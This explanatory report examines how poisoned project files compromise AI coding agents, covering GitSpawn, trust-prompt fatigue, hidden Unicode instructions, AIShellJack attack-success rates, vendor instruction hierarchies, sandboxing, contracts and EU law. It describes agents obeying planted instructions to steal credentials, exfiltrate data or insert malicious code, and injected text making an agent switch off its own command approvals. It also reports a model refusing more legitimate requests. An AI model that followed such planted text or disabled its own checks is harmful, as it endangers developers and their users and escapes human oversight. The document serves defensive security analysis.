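A well-worded warning doesn't help users decide if the program has already run. Anthropic's earlier patches dealt with several such cases. The third-party *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) also records that version 2.1.69, released on 5 March, fixed a fault that silently enabled every server in .mcp.json on the first run.

On 1 September 2026 the security company Manifold Security disclosed GitSpawn, eight flaws in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that the agents run Git in the background to check the current branch and which files have changed. Git reads a configuration file in the project's hidden .git folder, where some settings can name a program for Git to run. The agents left those settings active, so an attacker could use one to run a program outside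 the agent's sandbox, with the developer's full permissions and no approval prompt.

That file configures Git, not the agent, so it is not a shared AI configuration file. GitSpawn still shows whether the trust prompt appears early enough.

| Agent | When the program could run | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | By version 2.1.196 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | None by 1 September |
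| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | None by 1 September |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | None by 1 September |
| goose | When the user ran its review command, which showed no trust prompt | Version 1.44.0 |

Cursor and OpenAI had also released fixes. A second route in Claude Code, through its code-review command ultrareview, still worked in version 2.1.252. According to Anthropic's release notes, the command has required a trusted folder when started from a terminal or script since 22 October, and since 30 October it has also checked for trust before running Git when used inside a session.

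Anthropic had already dealt with the startup problem in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, which no longer ran Git's status check before the user accepted the trust prompt. Manifold found the same startup behaviour in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026. VS Code and the JetBrains editors had needed similar fixes several years earlier. A vendor that treats the prompt as its security boundary therefore has to retest it with each release.

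GitSpawn works only if the project arrives as ordinary files, including the .git folder, for example in an archive or on a USB stick, because cloning does not copy Git's local configuration. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that this reverses the usual sense of danger. As far as this attack is concerned, a web agency could safely clone a stranger's repository but would be at risk if it opened an old website that a client had handed over as a folder. A user who trusted projects based on how well they knew the sender could easily have trusted the wrong one.

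Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes another flaw, which attackers could exploit through an ordinary clone of a repository. Cursor's command-line agent has an option to work in a separate copy of the project. With this option on, the agent ran a setup command from the repository before it showed the trust prompt. The command ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned it on.

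Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026, and within three days Cursor had changed the setup command to run only after the prompt. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so people on older versions got no official notice that the command ran before their prompt appeared. According to Manifold, the command still ran outside the sandbox after the update.

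### Build servers, where nobody answers

Companies also run coding agents on build servers, for example to review pull requests. Anthropic's official GitHub action starts Claude Code through a programming interface, with no terminal where a prompt could appear. Google says the same of automated runs of Gemini CLI. Adversa AI demonstrated an attack on build servers that worked without anyone pressing a key.

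The person who set up the build decided to let an agent work on outside contributions, but they made that decision before the pull request existed. They could not have knowingly agreed to a particular program in a settings file that someone wrote months later.

A tool can refuse to load a project's configuration when nobody is there to answer a trust prompt. Cursor does roughly this, according to a *Feature Request* on its forum. In automated runs, its agent could not use MCP tools until someone had trusted the project through the interactive interface, even if the user had configured the server personally. The person who posted the request wanted a way around this requirement because it broke unattended work.

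In a terminal, Claude Code's ultrareview command now asks the user whether to trust the folder. Elsewhere, it refuses to run unless the script includes an explicit option to trust the folder. Colleagues can see that option when they review the script, but it approves the folder in advance, whatever a contributor later puts there.

Adversa AI recommends a check that fails whenever a pull request adds or changes .mcp.json, so a person has to review the file before the agent runs. That person decides whether to trust the file once it exists and they can read it. Most teams should rarely be interrupted, because the check fails only when that file changes.

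### Do people read what they approve?

The best figures on approval are for the prompts an agent shows before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

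Users who approve 97% of commands may still be paying attention, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the plans that Claude Code presents before a larger task, 39% of which users reject. This shows that people do not accept everything the agent proposes. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejections are weak evidence of how well they notice danger.

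Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text usually contained enough information to recognise the danger.

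The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Even early on, the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. However, Anthropic's usage data suggests that many users want fewer approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started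 with permission checks off.

Browser users heeded some warnings more often than SecurityWeek suggests when it compares Claude Code's trust prompt to Chrome's security warning, "which almost everyone almost always 'allows'". In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but only a third of Firefox's. The design of the warning appeared to make a large difference.

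A browser shows a malware warning when it detects a specific sign that a site may be malicious, whereas a trust prompt appears for every new folder, and nearly all of those folders are harmless. Repetition also dulls attention quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings and found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

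None of these studies tested whether developers understand a trust prompt or notice a poisoned instruction file, and Anthropic's 13.6% figure can't be used to estimate either. A trust prompt appears once per folder, so it should be less tiring than dozens of command prompts. But a command prompt shows what is about to run, whereas Claude Code's trust prompt in TrustFall did not. Researchers could test how developers respond by giving them unfamiliar projects, poisoning some of the files, and recording who opens the files, who refuses and what each person believes they have approved.

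Until someone does this, an accepted trust prompt shows mainly that the user wanted to work in the folder. A vendor can fairly hold the user responsible for choosing a project from a dubious source, but it has a much weaker case for holding them responsible for a program it didn't mention in the prompt.

### Making refusal the default

Adversa AI wants a separate prompt before MCP servers start, with "No, exit" as the default answer. Claude Code already showed such a prompt, in red, when a project's settings would switch off permission checks. Changing the default means a willing user has to press one extra key, and it stops people who press Enter without reading. But exiting doesn't help someone who has work to do, and people who learn that the agent opens only after "yes" will soon choose "yes" just as automatically.

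The agent could instead open the project without running its programs. VS Code offers this as Restricted Mode, and Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* advises users to stay in it when in doubt. Zed, a code editor, opens every new project in a similar mode, which blocks the project's MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for the editor) and shows an exclamation mark in the title bar. Users can click the mark when they want those features. By then they have a reason to think about whether to trust the project, and someone who only wants to read the code never has to decide.

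How much still works after a user declines to trust a folder matters. Zed keeps running the tools that the user has installed for all projects. In an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI switched off the user's own custom commands along with the project's, and asked before every use of a tool, even if the user normally let tools run without asking. This was safe, but a developer who declined to trust one folder then faced repeated prompts, which encourages developers to accept the next one.

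An employer could use managed settings to block projects' servers, so that staff don't have to answer the trust prompt. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI said he had not often seen companies use these settings securely.

### Separate consent for programs and text

If tools asked for separate consent, a developer could accept a project's instruction files without letting its programs run. Claude Code's older prompt allowed something close to this. Not every project would need the extra question. In Kapner and colleagues' sample of public repositories with agent configuration, only about a third had MCP settings, though some of the others would have had hooks.

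A separate review has to cover every kind of program. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex's separate review covers hooks but not MCP servers. A Codex user could therefore study a hook carefully and refuse it after an equally powerful MCP server had already started.

Consent to text will always be less informed, because nobody can fully predict what a model will do with it. Accepting an instruction file should therefore not count as approving the commands the agent runs because of it. The agent would still have to ask about risky commands or limit them in some other way, so separate consent does not solve the problem of frequent approval prompts.

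### Showing what will start

Gemini CLI listed only the servers' names, which an attacker can choose. The prompt should show the command that will run and include a plain-language notice if that command downloads code from the internet.

Users also have to be able to see everything they are approving. Adversa AI describes a later attack, DeepJack, in which a link opened Cursor's prompt for installing an MCP server and the dangerous part of the command scrolled out of view. Since 30 October, Claude Code has not let users approve a recently blocked action from its permissions menu if they cannot read the action in full, including when the terminal window is too short. Vendors could apply the same rule to trust prompts. But seeing the whole command is not always enough. *A symlink-hijack RCE in six AI coding agents* (Adversa AI, 2026) describes a file copy that looked harmless but overwrote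 the agent's own settings.

A list also covers only what the agent recognises as a program, so it would have missed both GitSpawn and Datadog's attack on Claude Code. A user who sees two familiar servers may wrongly conclude that nothing else will run. Long lists also bring back fatigue, so the prompt should leave out harmless preferences and put anything new at the top.

### Showing decoded hidden text

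A prompt that displays an invisible instruction in readable letters would meet the conditions for informed consent better than most prompts do. It would appear rarely if the agent checked only for misused Unicode tag characters, and it would show the user the suspicious sentence, which GitHub's file warning does not.

But the agent could remove such text and notify the user, so by the NEAT standard the question is unnecessary. A yes-or-no question would also give the attacker another chance, because the demand hidden in the Rules File Backdoor was worded as a security requirement, and a hurried user might believe it.

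Claude Code warns users when a value in an MCP server's configuration begins or ends with hidden whitespace. It names the affected field but leaves the value unchanged. Anthropic designed this warning for mistakes such as a badly pasted password, and it does not decode hidden instructions.

### Asking again when a file changes

A user's answer to a trust prompt can still apply after the files it covered have changed. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* calls this the trust persistence problem and describes it in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Miasma and AIR's Plugin4Shell attack could both exploit it.

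LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a design that limits the problem. The design stores approvals in the user's own configuration, so a file in the repository can never approve itself. It also records a fingerprint of each server's definition and asks the user again if the definition changes. For a server at a fixed remote address, one approval covers all the linked working copies of a repository. Each working copy needs its own approval for a program on the user's own machine, where a wrong answer could do more damage.

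As with Codex's hooks, a fingerprint of the definition does not cover the scripts it calls. The agent could fingerprint local scripts too, but developers edit these often and would get more prompts. The fingerprint would still not cover code that a program downloads when it runs.

For instruction files, the number of extra prompts would depend on the project. Most of the older Cursor rules that Sun and colleagues studied never changed, so they would have produced no repeat prompts. A team that edits AGENTS.md every day would soon tire of the prompts. The agent could reduce the burden by showing only the changed lines and skipping edits the user made in the same session. Miasma showed why it should not skip a change merely because Git names a trusted colleague as the author.

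## Can the agent itself refuse or contain a poisoned file?

Scans, reviews and trust prompts are meant to catch a poisoned file before the agent acts on it. These checks would matter less if the model reliably refused malicious instructions, or if the agent could do no harm by following them.

### Invisible instructions

In Reverse CAPTCHA, published in March 2026, Graves asked five language models trivia questions with an invisible instruction after the first word. The instruction was to give a particular wrong answer, and Graves counted a reply as compliant if it contained only that answer. Graves hid the instruction using either tag characters or the binary code made of zero-width characters.

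Graves tested the models at four levels. At the first, they got no hint. At the second, Graves used the system prompt to name the invisible characters and tell the models that they encoded an instruction, and at the third he also explained how to decode them. The fourth level kept the full explanation but changed the hidden text from a plain request to an order to ignore all previous instructions. Graves ran every test with and without a tool that let the model write and run Python programs, and graded 8,308 replies. The table averages over both encodings and all four levels.

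| Model | Complied without the tool | Complied with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because it lets a model decode the characters with a short program instead of recognising them. When models got no hint, though, compliance stayed low, at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0 and 11% with it. With both the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every message in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those but about 70% of the zero-width messages.

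A coding agent nearly always has a tool of this kind, so the question is whether it would also get a hint. Graves notes that an attacker who controls only a document can't add a hint to the system prompt, and interprets the high rates as a measure of what models can decode. Someone who writes an instruction file is in a stronger position, because the agent treats the whole file as guidance. But a human reviewer could notice a hint written in readable text.

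The low rates without hints are hard to reconcile with Pillar Security's demonstration, in which Cursor's agent followed invisible instructions in a rule file. But Pillar gave no success rate, and Graves put the hidden text in a question rather than in a file the agent is meant to follow, so neither result shows how often hidden instructions in a rule file would work.

The order to ignore previous instructions also affected models differently. Averaged over both tool conditions, adding this order cut Claude Opus 4's compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% and GPT-5.2's from 11.8% to 6.1%, perhaps because training had made them less likely to follow text containing that phrase. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from 43.7% to 59.6%. Newer models have since replaced all five tested models.

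### Readable instructions in a rules file

Most of the known attacks used readable text, which a model doesn't have to decode. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents obeyed such text. Its test system, AIShellJack, paired each of five rule files from the awesome-cursorrules collection with a suitable open-source project. It then added one malicious instruction at a time and asked the agent to refactor (reorganise) the project's code.

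The 314 instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They ranged from listing the machine's environment variables to creating user accounts or searching for passwords. The researchers set both editors they tested, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to run commands without asking.

When Cursor chose the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On a single TypeScript project, the researchers also compared editors and models:

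| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the paper's text, 73.9% in its table |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The editor had more effect than the model on how often the malicious command ran. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran it far more often in Cursor than in Copilot, so something in the software around the model must have affected what it did.

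In 44.9% of the runs with Copilot and Gemini, the attack failed and the agent ran only ordinary development commands. The researchers didn't record the models' reasoning, so the agent may have spotted the attack and refused it, or may have passed over it. Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, changing the developer's request made little difference, but changing how the malicious instruction was framed reduced the number of successes from 19 to zero.

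An attack counted as a success if the agent ran the malicious command, even if the command didn't finish. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of successful attacks had done everything intended.

These figures are for the models and editors of spring 2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats them without testing newer models.

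### How newer models compare

Vendors now report much lower rates in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. It gives a 0.41% success rate for prompt injection against the model in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the model's behaviour, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

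Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. But on coding and computer-use tests, its scores were between those of Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview, so resistance doesn't improve on every test with each release.

The change is clearest for agents that browse the web. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for attacks:

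| Model | Model alone | With Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

For the two weaker models, the safeguards around the model stopped most attacks. A developer's protection therefore depends on the model the agent runs and the safeguards the vendor has switched on. A developer who picks a cheaper or older model may be much less protected.

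A model that resists prompt injection better can also refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 withstood prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. On security-related tasks in Claude Code, it also refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it refused more legitimate ones too.

Even a very low success rate can matter when there are many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. At that rate, a poisoned file that reached 10,000 sessions would succeed in about 41 of them.

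The larger problem is that tests of prompt injection usually put the hostile text in something the agent was only asked to read, such as a web page. A model can learn to ignore an instruction there and still carry out the same instruction from AGENTS.md, because vendors also train it to follow that file. In October 2026, Codex still obeyed the poisoned AGENTS.md from the Downloads folder in more than 90% of Forever Security's attempts, and Claude Code followed a different file in about half.

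### How vendors rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, instructions from the "developer" (here, a company that builds a product on the model), instructions from the user, and default guidelines. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher in the chain delegates it to them.

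That version uses AGENTS.md as an example of delegation. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature implicitly wants it to follow relevant instructions in the project's AGENTS and README files. OpenAI leaves the model to judge how far this goes:

- It should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
- It should follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk.
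- It should ask about those that the user may intend but that could have serious side effects.
- In other cases, it should make its best guess and tell the user plainly what it assumed.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with the previous one and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". AGENTS.md therefore probably still ranks below the user's own words but well above a random web page.

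The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. It also lets users override the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions, which nobody could override before. This would weaken the defence against poisoned files if a model mistook permission in a file for permission from the user. However, Mowshowitz cites an AI model's assessment that the change has no practical effect. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

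The software can weaken the ranking by presenting a file's text to the model from a trusted position. *AGENTS.md* (2026), apparently a copy of Codex's documentation, describes a setting that adds guidance on AGENTS.md files to the "user instructions message". Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a message alongside what the user types, and Liu and colleagues describe Cursor's rules as system-level instructions. In each case, the model has to allow for the possibility that a stranger wrote the text.

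The AGENTS.md project has a ranking of its own. According to Lossless Group, which quotes its FAQ, the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence over files higher up, and the user's chat prompt overrides them all. (Augment Code's complaint that the format has no order of precedence is therefore too strong, at least for nested files.)

OpenAI reports that training models on tasks designed around ranking instructions improves several of their safety properties. But ranking helps only when instructions conflict, and a poisoned instruction rarely conflicts with the user's request. In Backslash Security's test, the user told Codex to say hello and the file contained an instruction to copy the credentials first, so Codex could do both. The user could have overruled the file only if they had known what was in it.

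### A file that the agent is meant to obey

An agent that treated AGENTS.md as untrusted data, the way it should treat a web page, would ignore the house style and test commands along with any malicious instructions. OpenAI's approach of judging each instruction by its relevance and risk keeps the file useful, but it works much better against some attacks than others.

The agent's own judgment works well when an instruction is plainly dangerous. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered them. The model finds instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access, and it asks the user before doing anything. A model that applied the same standard to Backslash's file would have asked why a project needed a copy of the developer's cloud credentials. But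 Backslash used a non-interactive mode, where nobody would have been able to answer, so the agent would have had to refuse or stop.

It works less well when the instruction looks like normal work, as Miasma's instruction to run a setup program did. The model would need information about who added the program and why. OpenAI recommends that companies building on its models supply this kind of information, such as how aware the user is of what a tool returns. A coding agent could include when AGENTS.md first appeared and whether the user has ever opened it. The name of the last person to change the file would be less useful, because Miasma put the real maintainers' names on its commits.

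The October 2025 version of the Model Spec gives the example that an AGENTS.md file in the current folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder. A year later, Forever Security's customer was running the agent in a Downloads folder that contained an AGENTS.md file. The file's name suggested that it could be trusted, but its location suggested otherwise, and in Forever's tests Codex usually relied on the name.

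Liu and colleagues argue in their 2026 article that better training can't fix the root cause, which is that the model receives trusted and hostile text as one sequence. They expect filters to remain fragile until agents can separate the two by design. The low rates in recent system cards suggest that training can achieve more than their argument implies. Separation would also do little about a poisoned instruction file, because the agent would treat the file as trusted text. Someone would still have to decide whether the file should be trusted.

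### Limiting what the agent can do

Containment can work even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that choices about memory, access to tools and delegation between agents can contain a weakness or amplify it. It says model developers, users and the companies that deploy agents share responsibility for security.

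**Isolated execution** means running the agent in a sandbox, container or virtual machine that holds only the files it needs. In AIShellJack, 62.7% of attempts to leave something running on the machine succeeded. If the agent ran in a disposable environment, deleting that environment would remove those changes. But the hooks and MCP servers that a settings file starts have to run inside the environment too, because a program outside it has the developer's full access.

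The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. Liu and colleagues cite a Copilot flaw that could let injected text make the agent turn off the approval requirement for its own commands. Settings managed by an employer, or a virtual machine that the agent can't configure, would prevent this.

**Limited network access** stops an agent from sending data out or fetching more malware. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 55.6% of AIShellJack's tests, although only nine of the 314 instructions were of this type. In Backslash's test, blocking the network kept the copied credentials on the machine. But an agent with no network access can't install libraries or look up documentation, so most developers will need to allow some addresses. They could allow only the package registries their project uses, but Miasma also spread through npm, which is one such registry.

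A developer can limit which credentials an agent could steal by keeping cloud keys and personal tokens out of its environment and giving it a short-lived token for one repository. Limiting the token to one repository would have protected four of the five repositories that Miasma infected with one maintainer's stolen token. The agent could still misuse whatever access its task requires, and any source code it can read may be confidential.

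Stripping invisible characters before the text reaches the model removes the problem Graves measured, though the filter has to keep the ones that emoji and some languages need. Graves also suggests that the agent's software raise an alarm when the model writes a program to decode such characters, and that vendors train models not to follow instructions they decode. The alarm would sometimes go off during legitimate work on text-handling software.

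| Measure | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Damage to the rest of the machine; programs that outlast the session | Damage to the project; anything that runs outside the isolated environment |
| Limited network access | Sending data out; downloading malware from sites not on the list | Deleted or altered files; malicious packages from permitted registries |
| No stored credentials | Theft of keys; spread to the developer's other accounts | Misuse of the access that the task needs |
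| Stripping invisible characters | Instructions that a reviewer can't see | All readable instructions |

None of these measures stops an agent from writing malicious code into the project. Liu and colleagues changed their poisoned rule to have the agent put the malicious command in the project's own code. In 277 of 314 tests on one project, the agent wrote code containing the malicious pattern.

An isolated environment can't prevent this harm, because the developer wants to use the code outside it. The code then runs wherever the product runs, with the permissions of the developer, a server or a customer. The script that Pillar's hidden instruction added to a web page would have reached visitors even if the agent had no network connection or passwords.

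Preventing that requires checking the code before it leaves the environment. A conventional code scanner can help a reviewer find concrete signs, such as an operating system call the feature doesn't need, but it is less likely to catch a change that could pass for an ordinary mistake.

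## What contracts, law and standards require

When every safeguard fails, who bears the loss depends on what the tool vendor promised in its contract and on whom a court or regulator can order to pay. A vendor that promised nothing may still owe compensation under a statute. Security agencies and industry bodies also publish advice on who should check shared configuration files. This advice isn't binding, but a court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

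### What the vendors' terms promise

In their standard terms, the main tool vendors make the customer responsible for what the agent produces, and often for what it does. They don't promise to inspect third-party files.

Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, the standard contract for Cursor, make users responsible for "bearing all risks associated with" its suggestions. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates this change to 19 June 2025, about three months after Cursor told Pillar Security that users were responsible for rule files. Users who let Cursor run code automatically also accept the risk of data loss and security vulnerabilities, and must arrange their own safeguards, testing and monitoring. Yet Anysphere forbids them to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate the Service". They can still scan their own rule files, but on a literal reading, testing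 how Cursor handles a poisoned one might break the contract.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to people who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan. They hold the user responsible for "all Actions", which Anthropic defines as things the service does on the user's behalf "based on your Inputs". The terms don't settle whether an action prompted by a stranger's AGENTS.md is based on the user's inputs. A user could argue that it isn't, and Anthropic could reply that the user started the session and chose the folder.

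OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require individuals to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate. The "agentic features" section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes users responsible for the actions those features take and for supervising them. It is unclear whether this covers Codex, whose own section deals only with software licences.

Under GitHub's terms of 27 April 2026, users are responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". They also accept the risk of loss from files they download from GitHub, which would include a poisoned instruction file. GitHub may scan private repositories for active malware, but has not promised to.

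| Contract | What the customer is responsible for | Limit on the vendor's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US consumer terms | All inputs and actions | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, business terms | Judging whether outputs suit the use and need human review | 12 months' fees |
| Anysphere, standard terms for Cursor | All risks of suggestions and automatic execution | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
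| GitHub, standard terms | Reviewing, testing and validating output | No liability for lost data or indirect losses |
| OpenAI, individual terms outside Europe | Evaluating output | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, business agreement of May 2025 | All use of outputs | 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

All these vendors provide their services "as is", although OpenAI gives businesses one warranty. Their liability limits are low compared with the possible damage. If the limits are enforceable, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or Anysphere and $240 from OpenAI.

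The May 2024 version of Google's general Terms of Service limited the company's liability to individuals to the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees, and to businesses to the greater of $500 or 125% of 12 months' fees. Google adds separate terms for some products. Loyal Agents, which compared AI companies' terms in April 2026, found that the extra terms for paid Gemini subscribers did not substantively change how duties were allocated. That finding concerns the Gemini assistant, and Google's coding products may have other terms.

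### What business customers get

Businesses get somewhat better terms, but still no promise that anyone will check their files. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each party's liability to 12 months' fees and bar both from claiming damages for lost data. Anthropic agrees to defend customers only against third-party claims about intellectual property. If a poisoned file led Claude Code to plant a malicious script in a company's website and visitors sued, that clause would not require Anthropic to defend the company.

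OpenAI warrants in its May 2025 business agreement that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation says that Codex's sandbox blocks network access and a fault lets data out, a business customer can rely on that warranty. Individual users have no such warranty. The business agreement also removes the limit on liability for gross negligence, which is a much more serious failure than an ordinary mistake.

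According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, companies that license AI services directly from GitHub are covered by its Generative AI Services Terms, which replaced the separate Copilot terms in March 2026, while companies that buy through Microsoft are covered by their Microsoft agreements. The retired Copilot terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, left customers with "all responsibility" for their code, including any suggestions they used.

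Customers have less protection when they use preview features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. A July 2025 version of Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which larger Cursor customers sign, excluded all liability for beta services.

European consumers keep rights that a contract can't remove. In its European consumer terms of October 2025, Anthropic acknowledges a legal duty to provide services of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose. It otherwise limits liability to six months' fees or €100. The terms also forbid commercial use, so a freelance programmer who uses a personal plan for client work may have broken the contract before anything goes wrong.

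### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected hardware sold in the EU. It appears to cover a commercial coding agent that people install on their computers. It also appears to cover any remote processing the agent needs to work, if the vendor designed that processing or is responsible for it.

A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must have a "secure by default configuration" and a limited attack surface, meaning few places where an attacker can get in. It must protect programs and configuration from changes the user has not authorised. After release, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide free security updates and normally publish details of what it has fixed.

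Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must send these reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

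The reporting duty could apply even to attacks that vendors often describe as intended behaviour. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it does not exempt behaviour that the manufacturer intended. On a broad reading, an agent has such a weakness if it obeys an AGENTS.md file that a website has put in a Downloads folder. A vendor could answer that the weakness lies in the user's choice of folder. No court has settled which reading is right.

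The meaning of "secure by default" is equally uncertain for a project's settings file. Critics could argue that a product isn't secure by default if one keypress starts programs the product hasn't named. Vendors could answer that nothing starts until the user agrees. National authorities will have to decide. They can order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines don't compensate users.

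The Act requires much less of people who share files. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its introductory text says that merely hosting a product on an open repository or collaboration platform does not count as putting it on the market. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, imposes no general duty on hosts to monitor what users store. But a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, so a specific report to a code host or registry matters legally.

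### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

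A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, along with any relevant cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects in updates under its control and for failing to provide security updates needed to keep the product safe.

The directive bars manufacturers from limiting this liability by contract. The $100 and €100 limits would not apply to a valid claim under it.

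#### A developer loses data

Suppose a developer in the EU clones a project, is asked only whether they trust the folder, and says yes. The project's rules file contains an instruction to clear out old material before starting work, and the AI agent deletes a folder of the developer's own files elsewhere on the machine.

The claim may fail at the start, because the directive compensates for destroyed or corrupted data only if the data are not used for professional purposes. Its introductory text also excludes data used for both private and professional purposes. A hobbyist could claim for a lost personal project or family photographs, but an employee could not claim for the company's lost source code. The company could not claim either, because only natural persons can. The company and the employee would have to rely on the contract or national negligence law. The European Commission had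 proposed a separate law to make claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The hobbyist would also need to have suffered a material loss. Someone who could restore the folder from a backup at no cost generally would not have suffered one. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not a leak in itself, such as the theft of credentials.

Whether the new rules apply also depends on when the agent was released. Coding agents often receive several updates a week, and courts have not yet decided when an update brings an agent first sold before 9 December 2026 under those rules.

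The central dispute would be whether the agent was defective. The developer could argue that cloning strangers' projects is a foreseeable use, and that an agent should ask before deleting files outside the project on a stranger's instruction. The generic prompt alone would not be a sufficient defence for the vendor because, according to the directive's introductory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The vendor would answer that the agent's purpose is to follow project instructions, and that the public can't expect it to detect every harmful sentence. The developer's case would be stronger if the instruction was in invisible characters, which software can easily find but a reader can't see.

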